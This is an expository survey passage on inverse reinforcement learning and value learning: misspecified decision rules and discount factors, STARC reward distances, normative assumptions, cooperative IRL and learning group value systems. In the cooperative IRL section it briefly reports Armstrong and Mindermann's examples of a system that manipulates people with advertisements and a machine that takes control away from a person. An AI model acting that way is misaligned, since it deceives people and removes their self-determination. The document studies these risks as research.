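In practice, researchers assume a decision rule they know is only roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze how wrong it can be. Let f be the rule the analyst assumes and g the rule the person follows. With unlimited data, the analyst infers a reward R_h such that f(R_h) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. The assumed rule is robust to the error if R_h always has the same optimal policies as R*. A stricter test requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

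One of the rules studied is Boltzmann rationality. Like an entropy-regularised agent, a Boltzmann-rational agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones. But it evaluates each action as if all its later actions would be optimal, while an entropy-regularised agent takes the randomness of its own future actions into account.

| Assumed rule | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
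|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't give the ranking |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any rule that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong temperature |
| Entropy-regularised | A wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | A wrong temperature |

Suppose Ann chooses the better lane 90% of the time on both the dry road and the wet road, no matter how much better it is. An analyst who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with λ = 0.1 will infer that the better lane is worth 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.22 more per step on both roads. The true differences are 0.08 on the dry road and 0.04 on the wet one. The analyst overestimates both differences but still recommends the better lane on each road.

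The Boltzmann model therefore works despite many kinds of carelessness. It fails if the person usually takes the worse action, as people with a systematic bias sometimes do. If Ann underestimated how far a car skids and took the fast lane on most wet days, the analyst would wrongly conclude that she preferred the fast lane on wet days.

#### A distance between rewards

An exact match of optimal policies is a demanding test, and an analyst may be content with a reward that is nearly right. But the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is a poor guide to how different two rewards are. A reward and the same reward multiplied by 1,000 are far apart although they rank all policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close together although their rankings are opposite. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that avoid this. Skalse and Abate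 (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, compute one of them in three steps:

1. Replace each reward by the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The distance between Ann's reward and Ben's is 0 on the dry road alone and 1 on the wet road alone. If both surfaces can occur, it is 0.56.

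Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that this distance bounds the worst-case loss from using the wrong reward, both above and below. Suppose a system switches from one policy to another that is at least as good under the learned reward. The most it can lose under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance and at least a smaller constant times the distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small exactly when the distance is small. Any other distance with these two properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

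#### Small errors in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor γ, however small, can put the learned reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, in any environment where actions make a difference. In 2022, they had presumed that a small error in γ would lead to only a small error in the reward. They describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, but 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, and a right angle gives about 0.71. A constant reward, which carries no information, is also at a distance of 0.5 from the true one.

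The formula for an entropy-regularised agent shows how this happens. If the true discount factor is γ and the analyst assumes γ_h, the learned reward is

λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ_h Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′), with v arbitrary.

Taking away the part that is harmless under the true γ leaves

λ log π(a|s) + (γ − γ_h) Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′).

The first term is the true reward, up to shaping. The second is a spurious bonus for reaching states with a high v, and since v can be any function, the bonus can outweigh everything else.

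In the two-state environment, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the assumed one is 0.89. If v(A) is 0.77 higher than v(B), as it is under the true reward, the spurious bonus for reaching A is negligible, at 0.01 × 0.77, or about 0.008. But v(A) = −1,000 and v(B) = 0 would fit the behaviour equally well. The bonus is then −10, and the optimal policy under the learned reward is to leave A permanently, which loses about 5.6 compared with staying in A.

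The learned reward does this damage only if it assigns about −1,000 to moving from A to B and +890 to moving back, while the largest true reward or penalty is 0.69. An analyst who kept rewards within reasonable limits would never choose this one. The theorem describes the worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards might avoid it, provided the set still contains the true reward. For example, if only one transition has any reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are optimal.

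With people, the error in γ may not be small. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of human discount rates vary widely. Many behavioural studies also suggest that people discount hyperbolically, which makes them much more impatient about a delay that starts now than about the same delay a year from now. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that most IRL methods instead assume a constant discount factor.

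#### Other small errors

A slightly wrong model of the transitions can do as much harm. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these movements, and another could give −1 for the straight movement and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If movements to the left have the opposite rewards, the agent behaves identically under both functions. Without the slipping, it would go right under the first and left under the second.

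They also prove that no continuous decision rule is robust to small errors in the observed policy. A driver who takes the fast lane 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference from one who takes it 49.9% of the time, so a tiny error can make us mistake one for the other. This is less alarming than it sounds because the distance used to measure the error ignores the scale of the rewards. Confusing these two drivers therefore counts as the largest possible error, even though neither would lose much by taking the wrong lane.

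Experimental results have been more moderate than the worst case. The overview in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in the tests in *Human irrationality*, a wrong decision rule could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the rule became more accurate. It also mentions a study by Freedman and colleagues in which the analyst was wrong about the options open to the person, sometimes with catastrophic results.

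### Ways to supply the missing information

One idea is to infer an agent's reward from how it makes decisions internally, as well as from its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, holding a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program and we knew what each variable in the code stood for, we could read whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Working out what the variables are in a human brain is a hard problem in its own right.

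Armstrong and Mindermann's main proposal is to add normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. One candidate is that people take the best action more often than any other. This assumption rules out the reversed pair. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, it also lets an analyst who has the correct transitions and discount factor find the optimal policies without knowing the exact decision rule. It seems reasonable for choosing a lane, but much less so for saving for old age or giving up smoking.

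No observation can confirm that an assumption of this kind is correct. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most of us would call this a bias, and would call paying more for better chocolate a preference, but we can't make that distinction from a record of the prices alone.

#### Learning biases where the goal is known

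If the analyst knows what someone is trying to achieve in one task, the analyst can infer the person's planner from their mistakes in that task and use it to interpret other tasks. Suppose a carmaker pays Ann in a simulator so that both lanes are equally good for her, and she still takes the fast lane 69% of the time. With λ = 0.1, this habit has the same effect as an extra reward of 0.08 for the fast lane. If she also takes it 69% of the time on a real dry road, the habit fully explains her choices and she has no preference between the lanes. An analyst who ignored the habit would infer a preference of 0.08 for the fast lane.

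*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tests whether a system can learn the decision rule from data. According to the overview, the system learned the decision rule and the reward in two separate steps, and the approach met significant practical difficulties. Learning a bias well can still be worth the effort. In another example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person always avoids a dangerous hole, while an over-optimistic one takes the risk and so reveals which of two rewards they prefer.

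The method moves the normative assumption to the training task, where the analyst has to be sure of the participant's goal. A volunteer in a simulator may care about finishing early or impressing the experimenter as well as about the payment. The analyst also has to assume that the same bias operates outside the laboratory.

#### Asking people

Skalse and colleagues point out that different sources of data can each rule out rewards that the others leave open. For example, a carmaker can't learn from any number of recordings whether drivers dislike wet roads, but it could ask them. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with demonstrations to learn what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it.

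A person's answers to questions about their values are also behaviour produced by a planner. The person might be a contrary teacher, who gives the opposite of the true answer to every question. We can safely dismiss that possibility in ordinary life, but only by making another normative assumption. Smaller distortions are harder to dismiss. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions changes how people assess their own values.

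#### Letting people and the system interact

In cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows that reward. This gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn more about the reward before it acts. A demonstration designed to teach can be far more informative than ordinary behaviour. If Ann knew that the carmaker was trying to learn her weights, she could choose roads on which her choice of lane would reveal them.

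The machine still needs a model of how people teach, which plays the same role as the planner. Interaction also lets the machine influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. They also show that if a person's policy is not optimal, a machine that maximises the person's reward can increase that reward by taking control away from them. To prevent this, the designers would have to include the person's wish to decide for themselves in the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination.

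#### Aiming for less

As with a known decision rule, ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. It is harmless for predicting Ann's lane or copying her, because all the pairs in the table produce the same driving. But it matters for helping her drive better, because the best lane under the first pair is the opposite of the best lane under the second.

A narrow aim is more useful once an assumption settles the sign. An error in the relative size of Ann's weights then does no harm on roads where one lane is clearly better for her. However, the analyst must know in advance which situations the system will meet, and people most want help in unfamiliar situations, where their own choices are a poor guide.

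### Whether people are like-minded agents

Even with every driver's weights in hand, the carmaker would still have to decide what the drivers have in common. The like-minded model assumes that the noise around w* is independent, but human biases are often shared. A shared bias b changes the model to

wᵢ = w* + b + ηᵢ.

Adding people doesn't cancel an error they all share, such as overrating speed. If Ann's weights are the true weights w*, the slow lane is better by 0.4 on the wet road. But if everyone gives safety 0.1 less weight than they should, the average driver prefers the fast lane by 0.2.

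We can't identify the shared bias b from the data either, because a population with common values w* and bias b behaves exactly like an unbiased population with common values w* + b. In the basic model, w* is just the centre of the population's weights, and showing that a machine should follow it requires a separate moral argument.

#### Several sets of values

A population may also have more than one centre. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) cites work in the social sciences and humanities suggesting that a society's values are better described as those of several groups than as one aggregate. In the paper's model, everyone shares an understanding of how far each option serves each value (a "grounding"), but each group has its own weights on those values.

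Their method uses pairwise comparisons to learn the grounding, the weights and who belongs to each group. They judge the result by its representativeness and conciseness. Representativeness is the average share of a person's choices that their group's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree.

Suppose 100 travellers each compare ten pairs of trips, and in five of the pairs the faster trip costs more. In those five, 60 travellers always choose the faster trip and 40 always choose the cheaper one. Everyone agrees about the other five. A single set of weights that favours speed has a representativeness of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Splitting the travellers into two groups, each with its own weights, raises representativeness to 1, with a conciseness of 0.5.

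A better fit with more groups doesn't prove that the groups are real. Even if people were noisy copies of one another, dividing them into more groups would improve representativeness, which can reach 1 if every consistent person has their own group. Conciseness helps detect groups that are almost the same, but it has no natural threshold for deciding whether a society has two sets of values or one set with a wide spread.

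Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply the method to real data on how people choose between train routes and examine whether the groups reflect the travellers' stated purposes, such as business or shopping. A match would show that the groups capture something real, but not necessarily a difference in values. The same person may pay for a faster route on a business trip and choose a cheaper one on a shopping trip. To separate values from circumstances, an analyst would need to observe the same people on several kinds of trip.

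This line of work has little evidence from people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions and learns a policy for each group, but its tests use synthetic MDPs. The 2026 study that combines comparisons with demonstrations simulates firefighters and a road network modelled on Shanghai's, where correlated values make an agent's weights harder to learn. These simulations can show whether a method recovers the weights of agents that follow the assumed decision rule, but not whether people follow it. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data generated with the standard decision rules.

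The shared grounding may also fail. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that within one society and one area of life, people usually agree on what a value means, and they measure how closely the learned grounding matches each person's judgements. People seem likely to agree on what makes a train journey comfortable, but they are less likely to agree on what counts as fairness or respect, especially across cultures.

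#### Who decides what counts as an error

Ben's weight of 0.9 on speed, which the like-minded model treats as noise, might come from a false belief about how dangerous fast driving is, or it might be what he wants after careful thought. He drives the same way in both cases, but a machine that serves him should correct for the false belief and respect the considered preference.

Judgements about rationality are less stable than judgements about grammar. Speakers who garble a sentence usually accept the correction, and John Rawls's comparison with grammar suggests that people would likewise recognise their own departures from a shared standard. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also describe experiments by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles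 where many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

If people were asked to label their own mistakes, their answers would therefore depend on who they are and which arguments they have heard. An analyst could rely on what people think after hearing the best arguments on both sides, but someone would have to decide which arguments to include and when to stop.
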